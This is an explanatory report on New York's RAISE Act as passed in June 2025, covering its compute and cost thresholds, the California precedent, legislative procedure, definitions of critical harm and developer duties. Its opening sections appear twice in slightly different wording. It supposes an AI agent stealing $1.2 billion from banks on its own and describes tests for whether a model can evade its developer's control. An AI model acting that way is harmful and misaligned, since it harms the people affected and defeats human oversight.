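# The New York RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: its provisions and how they were drafted

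## What the RAISE Act was and how New York passes a bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was a New York State bill that set safety duties for the few companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored it, and both chambers of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. It required these companies to write and publish a safety plan before releasing a model, report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

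Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after the legislature had agreed to change it. The changed version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so current law differs from the June text, the wording both chambers passed (print S6953-B).

### Why the bill counted computing

An AI model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training a language model starts with nearly random weights. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

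Each shift takes many multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation. The June text set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need nearly 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, and at an illustrative $4 an hour per chip, renting them would cost roughly $111 million.

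Lawmakers use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a proxy because it is hard to know before the model exists whether it could, for example, help someone build a weapon. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and a company planning a training run knows roughly how much computing it will use and at what price. The proxy is crude because better methods get the same ability out of less computing, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. The June text dealt with this kind of imitation, called knowledge distillation, through a separate, much lower cost threshold.

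The main cost threshold, $100 million, also excluded small firms. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from the spring of 2025, Bores said he chose the figure because people had objected that earlier regulation would cover startups. He guessed that the threshold covered fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

### The California bill that came first

Both numbers had already appeared in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them adapted for more than $10 million. The bill would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" (New York kept the phrase) before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The California legislature passed SB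 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's briefing, attributes Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to concern that the bill could stifle innovation. Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models posed comparable dangers.

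That complaint also applies to the RAISE Act, which kept the size test. The New York sponsors did reduce the requirements for developers. The June text had no shutdown requirement or outside audit, its duties applied when a company deployed a model instead of before training, and its threshold for property damage was $1 billion, up from $500 million in SB 1047. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, was not satisfied. Its president, Julie Samuels, told WXXI News in *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* that the group could accept state regulation but wanted rules for particular uses, such as health care decisions.

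On the podcast, Bores sorted AI bills by whether they addressed present or future harms and by whether they targeted a use or the model itself, and said he had bills in many of these categories. The RAISE Act addressed future harms because fewer legislators were working on them. Another reason to regulate the model for this purpose is that nobody sells an AI system for making a pathogen, so a rule tied to approved uses would have little to apply to.

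### Promises turned into duties

The bill was also based on voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, and on more that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting, in 2024. Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, reported Bores's view that the bill was largely an attempt to replicate these commitments and held companies to "even less than what they promised." The commitments included writing safety plans and "red teaming", which means attacking one's own model to find out what it can be made to do.

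He argued that the law could hardly be onerous, since companies had already promised to do what it required and many were doing it. In the Assembly's debate on the bill, he also cited an opponent's memo estimating that compliance would take one full-time employee. But he said some companies had not kept their promises. He told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that this had motivated the bill, and that companies were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without the public documents that describe a model's risks and test results.

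These two points are in slight tension, because the more faithfully companies were keeping their promises, the less the law would burden them and the less it would change. Bores responded by pointing to incentives. He said on the podcast that most people in the field were good actors, but that a company two months behind its rivals and facing a quarterly earnings report will be tempted to skip a test. He made the same case in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, arguing that when a competitor drops a safety step and reaches the market first, everyone else feels pressure to drop it too. A legal minimum takes away the reward for dropping it first. He also compared the conduct he wanted to prevent with that of tobacco and oil companies that knew their products did harm and publicly denied it.

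I find no gap in that logic, but how much the law was needed depends on how often companies broke their commitments, and the public case for the law included little evidence about that.

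## What the RAISE Act was and how New York passes a bill

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was a New York State bill that set safety duties for the few companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assemblymember Alex Bores of Manhattan, both Democrats, sponsored it, and both chambers of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. It required these companies to write and publish a safety plan before releasing a model, tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

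Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended version is now law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from the June text, which is the version both chambers passed (print S6953-B).

### Why the bill counted computing

An AI model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training a language model begins with weights that are close to random. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next word, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words.

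Each shift takes many multiplications and additions, and each of these counts as one operation. The June text set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need nearly 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, and renting them at an illustrative $4 an hour each would cost roughly $111 million.

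Lawmakers use the amount of training computing as a proxy for what a model can do because it is hard to know before a model exists whether it could, for example, help someone build a weapon. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and a company planning a training run knows roughly how much computing it will use and what that will cost. The proxy is crude because better methods get the same ability out of less computing, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. The June text dealt with this second technique, called knowledge distillation, through a separate, much lower cost threshold.

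The main cost threshold, $100 million, also kept small firms out. In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores said he chose the figure because people had objected that earlier regulation would sweep in startups. He guessed that it covered fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

### The California bill that came first

Both numbers had already appeared in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them adapted at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol" (New York kept the phrase) before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. SB 1047 passed the California Assembly 48–16 and the Senate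 30–9 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's briefing, attributed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 to concern that the bill could stifle innovation. Newsom also objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said this might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models posed comparable dangers.

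That complaint also applies to the RAISE Act, which kept the size test. But the New York sponsors reduced the burden on developers. The June text had no shutdown or outside audit requirement, and its duties began when a company was ready to deploy a model instead of before training. Its damage threshold was $1 billion, compared with $500 million in SB 1047. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, still opposed the New York bill. According to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, the group's president, Julie Samuels, could accept state regulation but wanted rules for particular uses, such as health care decisions.

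Bores partly answered this on the podcast. He sorted AI bills by whether they addressed present or future harms and whether they targeted a use or the model itself, and said he had bills of many of these kinds. The RAISE Act addressed future harms because fewer legislators were working on them. Another reason to regulate the model for this purpose is that nobody sells an AI system for making a pathogen, so a rule tied to particular uses would have little to apply to.

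### Promises turned into duties

The bill was also modeled on voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Leading companies made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and companies made more at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting, in 2024. These included writing safety plans and "red teaming", which means attacking one's own model to find out how it can go wrong. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that, in Bores's view, the bill largely tried to replicate these commitments. Bores said it held the companies to "even less than what they promised."

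He argued that a law requiring what companies had already promised to do, and what many were already doing, could hardly be onerous. In the Assembly's debate he also cited an opponent's memo, which estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. But he also said that companies had not kept their promises. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, reported him saying that this failure had motivated the bill. He said companies were skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model's risks and tests.

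The two claims are somewhat in tension. The more faithfully companies were keeping their promises, the less the law would cost them and the less it would change. Bores responded by pointing to incentives. He said on the podcast that most people in the field were good actors, but that a company two months behind its rivals and worried about quarterly profits will be tempted to skip a test. He made the same case in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, arguing that when a competitor drops a safety step and reaches the market first, everyone else feels pressure to drop it too. A legal minimum takes away some of the reward for dropping it first. He compared the conduct he wanted to prevent with that of tobacco and oil companies that knew their products did harm and publicly denied it.

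The reasoning about incentives is sound enough, but how badly New York needed the law depends on how often companies broke their commitments. The public case on that point was thin. Neither Andrews nor Transformer quoted Bores naming a company or a release.

On the day the bill passed, Gounardes (2025) compared AI to cars in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags, and why they should accept powerful AI without basic safeguards. The comparison supports the idea that safety should not be optional, but it fits the bill's design less well, because a seatbelt rule requires a specific device, while the June text mostly left each company to write its own plan. Bores defended that choice on the podcast, saying the state would not dictate exactly which tests to run.

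Industry opponents of the bill also criticized this feature. The AI Alliance, an association that includes IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislative leaders that the bill would create busy work without clear standards for what was satisfactory. It also argued that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might do. The first objection has some merit, because the June text relied heavily on the words "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining either. The second seems weaker, since the text required plans only for a short list of extreme harms.

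The sponsors varied in how they described the severity of the risk. In *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a May 2025 opinion piece, Bores and Gounardes wrote of "existential risks to humanity". Gounardes's June release used almost the same sentence, but with "catastrophic" in place of "existential". The release cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A reader can take that finding seriously and still doubt the talk of extinction. The bill did not depend on a risk of extinction, since its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries.

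### The proposed federal ban

Both sponsors said they would have preferred a national law. Bores told Transformer that the best version of the bill was a federal one, but "the optimal version is one that exists". In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting comparable federal rules. The ban could have blocked the RAISE Act before it took effect.

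The sponsors responded on 12 May, a month before their bill passed. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued that AI was changing too quickly for such a long freeze: "It can't be declared 'safe' and then left unmonitored for a decade." They presented the RAISE Act as evidence that a state could regulate and still have a thriving industry, but this was a prediction, since no state had yet tried a law of this kind.

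The House of Representatives passed the ban later that month as part of President Trump's tax bill. A Senate committee then softened it to let states keep regulating AI if they gave up federal broadband funding. WXXI News reported that Hochul wrote to Senate leaders in June to oppose the House version, arguing that it undermined states' right to protect their citizens. She defended New York's power to pass a law like the RAISE Act but did not commit to signing the act itself; her office said only that she would review it. Congress removed the ban before passing the tax bill, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, and by July 2025 Morgan Lewis was telling clients that state regulation might gain momentum as a result.

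### From two bills to one law

The federal threat was gone for the time being, so the bill's outcome depended on New York's procedure, which gives a governor unusual latitude to act after the vote.

Normally, one member introduces a New York bill in the Senate and another introduces the same text in the Assembly. Each bill has its own number, and legislators call the two "same-as" bills. For the RAISE Act, Gounardes's Senate bill was S6953 and Bores's Assembly bill was A6453. When a sponsor amends a bill, its number gains a letter. The first amended version, or print, is A, the second is B, and so on, according to the New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*. The RAISE Act's provisions changed between prints. In a podcast interview about the original print, Bores describes outside audits and whistleblower protections that are missing from print B.

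A bill can go to the governor only after both chambers have passed identical versions, so the second chamber usually sets its own bill aside and votes on the other chamber's copy, a step called substitution. Open States' log of the bill's progress, *S 6953* (2025), shows that the Assembly substituted S6953-B for A6453-B on 12 June and passed it the same day. The enacted bill therefore carries the Senate's number, even though Bores did much of the public arguing for it.

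Substitution also affected the timetable. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill that arrives during the session, and if she does nothing the bill becomes law. Once the legislature has formally adjourned for the year, she has thirty days, and doing nothing amounts to a veto. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explained that the constitution sets no date by which the legislature must deliver the bill to her. For bills that the Assembly passes first, the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly* allow 45 days for delivery when the Senate returns the bill on or after 1 June. The RAISE Act was a Senate bill, so this deadline, which would have fallen in late July, did not apply. The sponsor of a Senate bill can ask to have it held, by custom until the governor requests it.

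A contentious bill can take months to reach the governor. Legislators passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Governor Hochul asked for the bill to be delivered on 22 December and vetoed it. The RAISE Act reached her on 9 December 2025, almost six months after the vote.

The wait gives the governor time to bargain, which usually produces a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from a government watchdog group, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but does not want the bad press of a veto, so she signs it in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until she signs the second bill.

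The governor's staff, legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors work out these deals in private, and the public sees the exact wording only when the second bill is introduced, usually early the next year. The legislature is not obliged to keep its side of the deal, but Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped or vetoed, and MultiState wrote that no legislature had dared to go back on an agreement. Some of these amendments correct drafting mistakes, while others, in Reinvent Albany's view, gut the bill. Hochul has used them more than any earlier governor, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reach her.

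Hochul spent the weeks before Christmas 2025 negotiating a batch of chapter amendments, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence as Gov. Hochul signs stack* (2025), and the RAISE Act was among the bills she signed. In her signing memo, reproduced in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications". The chapter amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed the whole article that the June text had added to state law and replaced it with a new one.

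## How to tell which developers, models and harms were covered

The June text gave duties to "large developers" of "frontier models", and nearly all of those duties concerned the risk of "critical harm". A company could first check whether any of its models was a frontier model. If none was, it did not need to check the other definitions.

### The model

To meet the definition, a model trained from scratch had to both take more than 10^26 operations to train and have a compute cost above $100 million. Some summaries misstated this. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) and a machine-written summary on BillTrack50 put "or" between the conditions, and Morgan Lewis left out the operations count. A $120 million run of 8×10^25 operations fell outside the definition, as did a $99 million run of 2×10^26 operations. A commenter on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the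 bill noticed the gap left by the cost condition and thought it might get easier to exploit as hardware became cheaper.

The New York State Senate's text defined compute cost as the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. A company that owned its chips therefore had to price them as if it had rented them. Developers could leave out salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments. They made their own estimates, which had to be reasonable, and Zvi called this "as clear and generous as one could hope." Developers often train a model in stages, and because the text did not define "final training run", it was unclear whether the later stages counted.

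Some illustrative numbers show how much the price matters. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, which is lower than the round figure in the previous section because chips spend part of a run waiting for data. Then:

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4×10^14 per second = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.
- At $1.40 per chip-hour, the same run costs about $97 million.

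A run just over the operations threshold would meet the cost condition at the first price but not at the second. It would meet the condition only at prices above about $1.44 an hour. Because the definition fixed the price at the start of training, a later fall in prices could not take an existing model out of scope, but it could exempt the next model of the same size, as could a faster chip at the same hourly price.

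Developers have meanwhile been spending more. *Data on AI Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that spending on large training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of the hardware over the training period instead of using rental prices, so its figures are not directly comparable with the bill's measure. Still, cheaper computing would mainly have exempted models that had fallen behind the largest ones. That is reasonable if the main worry is what the newest models can do, but less so if a model that could help build a weapon in 2025 is just as dangerous when someone can train it for $60 million.

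The text also covered models made by knowledge distillation if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The larger model had to be a frontier model that met the two main conditions, so a model distilled from one that qualified only through distillation did not count. The New York State Senate's original March wording had no $5 million floor. Another commenter on Zvi's post pointed out that without it, an intern who spent a few hundred dollars distilling a very large open model could have produced a frontier model.

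### The developer

A large developer was a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company that trained its own frontier model from scratch automatically met the spending condition, because a model of that kind qualified only if it cost more than $100 million. The condition therefore mattered only for companies that distilled other companies' models.

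A firm that only distils models, at an illustrative $6 million each, would produce a frontier model every time, but after 16 of them it would have spent $96 million and still not be a large developer. It would become one with the seventeenth, which brings the total to $102 million. A firm that spent $4.9 million on each distilled model would never qualify, however many it made, because none of them would count as a frontier model.

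The distillation clause is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. According to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the clause was meant to ensure that New York's rules would apply to a company like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way. MultiState noted that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, took about 2×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations, well short of 10^26. If those estimates are right, neither was a frontier model, nor was any model distilled from them. DeepSeek would also have had to spend more than $100 million in total. The clause probably did not reach such a company in June 2025, though it might have later, once there were larger models to copy.

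The definition of "person" covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, but not government bodies. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt "to the extent" that they did academic research. A university that trained a frontier model to sell would presumably not have been exempt for that work.

R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter with nine signatories, attacked an earlier version of this exemption. It asked why the state would exempt Empire AI, its university computing project, if the models were inherently dangerous. The question is fair, since thieves could misuse a university's model as easily as a company's. The letter also argued that the exemption amounted to admitting that the whole effort was unnecessary, which does not follow. The exemption made little practical difference, because all 33 models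 that Epoch AI listed at 10^25 operations or more came from companies.

If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer responsible for the model, even if the recipient had never trained one. Responsibility did not shift if the developer granted an ordinary license or published the model's weights while keeping some of the rights.

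Finally, the text applied only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Morgan Lewis summarized this as availability to New York residents, which is too narrow, because a model partly developed in Manhattan would also have counted. MultiState expected the word "operating" to create a de facto national standard, and the letter's signatories objected to the same reach. A company selling access to a model could in principle have blocked New York customers, but one that published the weights could not have stopped people in New York from downloading and running the model.

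### Which models met the test

MultiState expected the bill to cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, which fits Bores's guess of fewer than ten companies. The public estimates from mid-2025 pointed to fewer. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so Epoch AI worked from hardware, training time and test scores. Only two of its numerical estimates exceeded 10^26 operations:

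| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | Meta | 5.2×10^25 | High precision |

Zvi, who consulted Epoch AI's figures, thought Grok-3 was probably the only model above the threshold. At the illustrative chip speed above, training it would have taken about 319 million chip-hours and cost about $640 million at $2 an hour, so it would have easily met the cost test. Whether Claude Opus 4 was above the threshold is much less certain, because Epoch AI thought its training had probably taken between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold.

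GPT-4.5 may also have been over the threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring computing from test scores on models whose computing it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 was too low by that factor, the true figure was 1.4×10^26. Epoch AI gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So when the legislature voted, outsiders could not tell whether the text covered only xAI or most of the companies MultiState named, though each company could do the calculation for itself.

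A July 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. A company could have trained a larger model without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate its size. The same summary estimated that training computing for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model trained with 6.4×10^25 operations would have a successor above 3×10^26 a year later, so the test would probably have reached more companies within a year or two of the vote.

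Like Newsom with SB 1047, the AI Alliance (2025) objected to judging models by size, and said smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives evidence for that claim. It reported that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. But if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to cover more of them, which is at odds with the AI Alliance's other argument that the bill would hurt startups.

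### Whether the bill burdened small companies

The claim about startups was the opponents' most public argument. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, and Zvi quoted one of its staff saying there were 9,000 of them. A month earlier, the group had signed the joint letter to legislators, which gave the number as "more than 2,000". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". He worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations.

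Bores replied that an army of lobbyists was portraying the bill as a burden on startups and that Clark's wording perpetuated the falsehood. He pointed again to the $100 million threshold. Zvi wrote that "exactly zero" of the 9,000 startups would have to do anything.

The definitions excluded most startups. A startup that paid to use OpenAI's model, or adapted an open one for its own customers, had not trained a frontier model or spent $100 million on one. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, argued that "every startup will eventually be covered" because costs added up over a company's whole life and included all its research. The $100 million total had no time limit, but it included only the compute cost of final training runs for frontier models. A startup could spend $100 million on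 small models over twenty years without being covered.

"Exactly zero" may go slightly too far as a general rule, though, because a startup can be rich. Transformer pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company led by Ilya Sutskever that has no revenue but that observers think is doing large training runs. The test was based on spending on computing, not sales, so such a company could have been a large developer before it had any customers. If Clark meant companies like that, "smaller" is accurate compared with Google. The sponsors could reasonably answer that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run can afford to write a safety plan.

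Distillation could have brought a few more companies under the Act. Zvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro for a forecast, and the output suggested that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more, starting with Cohere, would be making distilled models that cost over $5 million. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, and the extra six would have had duties under the Act only if each had also spent more than $100 million in total.

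A more plausible worry is that startups would suffer indirectly. *State AI patchwork takes shape*, published in June 2025 by the startup lobbying group Engine, conceded that the bill was unlikely to affect most startups directly, but warned that large developers might restrict the models startups build on. The AI Alliance made the same argument about open models, predicting that their developers would bar New York companies from using them. Neither group offered evidence that a developer planned to do this, and a company that sells access to its model would have lost revenue by giving up New York's customers. A company that gives its model away has less reason to keep New York users, so the worry deserves more weight for open models. How much more depends on what counted as critical harm and when a developer was responsible for what others did with its model.

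### Critical harm

Critical harm had to involve death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The text did not define "serious injury" or say whether losses from separate incidents should be added together.

A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. "Storage" matters because someone could steal a model that its developer had never released. "Materially enabled" covered less direct involvement, such as giving an attacker expertise they lacked, but the text did not define how much help was material.

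Finally, the harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by an AI model. That conduct had to occur with no meaningful human intervention and be something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a person did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or consist of soliciting or aiding such a crime. The phrase "if committed by a human" meant that a court would not have to decide whether software can intend anything.

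To count as a critical harm, an event had to be large enough and had to result from either a covered weapon or a model's conduct. That conduct had to be both autonomous and criminal. Readers often confused these requirements. Andrews listed the weapon and the autonomous conduct alongside the death toll, as if each were a critical harm by itself, and Zvi treated autonomy and criminality as alternatives.

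A further rule dealt with harm that another person inflicted. Such harm did not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

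Industry groups objected to holding developers responsible for other people's acts. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, wrote for the trade association NetChoice that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, and made the same point as the AI Alliance about unforeseeable harms. CCIA (2025), another trade association, writing before the final print, compared a developer to an engine maker whose engine explodes after a mechanic modifies it. But the June text did not require developers to foresee every misuse. An unlikely misuse did not meet the "probable consequence" condition, and a modification that no reasonable precaution could have stopped did not meet the last condition. The definition identified the outcomes that a developer's safety measures had to address, and did not require the developer to compensate anyone.

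The objection is stronger for open models. A developer that publishes its model's weights can easily foresee that someone will strip out the safeguards, and it cannot take the model back. Withholding the weights might be the precaution that would have prevented the harm. The bill did not specify whether a court should treat that as a reasonable "alternative design", so CCIA and the AI Alliance had grounds for concern.

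### Three hypothetical cases

If criminals used a frontier model to write malicious software but chose the targets and directed the attack themselves, $2 billion in resulting damage would not be a critical harm. The loss would be twice the minimum, but the attack would involve no listed weapon, and people would have directed it throughout. The answer would be less clear if the criminals typed one instruction and left the model to find the targets, break in and spread by itself. The act did not specify whether a single instruction was "meaningful" human intervention, and this becomes harder to judge as models do more on their own.

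Suppose a large developer runs an AI agent on its own frontier model, and the agent steals $1.2 billion from several banks without anyone telling it to. This is a critical harm even though the loss is smaller. The amount exceeds $1 billion, nobody intervened, theft is a crime that requires intent, and the developer's use of the model caused the loss. The rule about other people's conduct does not apply because no other person inflicted the harm. If the agent had run on a small model outside the definition of a frontier model, the same theft would not have been a critical harm.

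In the last case, an attacker releases a nerve agent and injures 150 people after getting help from a frontier model. At least 100 of the injuries have to be serious. Because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon, the harm can count even though a person was in charge, but the rule about other people's conduct now applies. If the model only repeated what was in a library textbook, it probably did not materially enable the attack, and the developer's release of it was probably not a substantial factor. The result would probably be different if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through the synthesis, and the developer had released it without an available filter that would have blocked those answers. If the attacker had used an ordinary bomb, the same 150 injuries would have fallen outside the definition, no matter how much the model had helped.

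## What a covered developer had to do, and the penalties for failing

Most of a large developer's duties under the New York State Senate's June text began when the developer was about to deploy a frontier model. Deploying meant using the model or making it foreseeably available to others, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with state or federal law. A company could therefore deploy a model without releasing it, for example by having its staff use the model to write the company's billing software.

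The bill also covered a developer's internal use of a model, which is easy to miss. Zvi took "deploying" to mean giving outsiders access, and MultiState wrote of a ban on "releasing" dangerous models. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, also thought the bill left out internal use until Bores corrected him. Bores said the sponsors had included it deliberately because he thought more of the risk was now coming from internal deployments.

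It was unclear whether the exceptions covered a company using one model to help build the next. The text exempted "training or developing the frontier model", which seems to mean the model in use, and evaluating that model or others, but it did not mention developing a different model. Under a literal reading, a company that had a finished model write code for its successor was deploying the finished one. Bores described the exemption more loosely, as covering testing, development and evaluation in general, and companies would surely have preferred his reading.

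### The safety and security protocol

Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to:

- describe reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm (mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, in the ways set out above) if the developer carried them out successfully;
- describe reasonable cybersecurity for the models within the developer's control, including protection against "sophisticated actors";
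- describe in detail how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- enable the developer "or third party" to comply with the act;
- designate senior staff responsible for compliance.

The words "third party" are puzzling because the June text imposed duties only on large developers. They may be left over from the outside audit provisions in earlier versions of the bill.

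Bores used "sophisticated actors" to mean foreign governments. He said on the podcast that normal corporate security was probably not enough for these models.

The testing requirement was the most demanding. The developer had to describe how it would test whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether someone could raise the risk of critical harm by misusing or modifying the model, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software, or using it to create another frontier model. Testing only the version that customers see would not have been enough, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and further training can remove the refusals. Labenz mentioned an experiment in which training on 6,000 examples, at a cost of about $25, dramatically changed a large model's behavior.

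The text did not list tests a developer had to run or a score a model had to stay under. It did require the developer to "implement" the protocol, so writing a good one and then ignoring it would have been a violation. No separate clause required the developer to keep following the protocol after deployment, so any such duty had to come from the word "implement".

### What the developer had to publish and keep

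The developer had to publish the protocol conspicuously and send the same version to the attorney general and the homeland security division. It could redact that version where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees or customers, or to withhold information that state or federal law controlled. For example, a company could reasonably have hidden the exact questions it used to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but it would have had more trouble justifying removing the whole chapter on chemical weapons.

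The developer made these redactions without asking anyone first. But either state body could choose to request the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, and compare it with the public copy. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions only the attorney general's access, but the act also gave access to the homeland security division.

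The developer had to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterwards. It is hard to say when the five years would have begun for a model with published weights, since people can keep copying and running the model after its developer stops offering it.

The developer also had to record the tests it used to assess the model, and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. It had to keep these records for the same length of time but did not have to publish them or send them to the state. Bores had complained that companies were releasing models without public safety cards. The June text would not have required those cards, so a company could have published its plan for testing a model without the results.

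Zvi thought most of the affected companies already published such plans and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. If he was right, the act required little new paperwork. Its requirement that the safeguards be adequate was more demanding.

### Unreasonable risk

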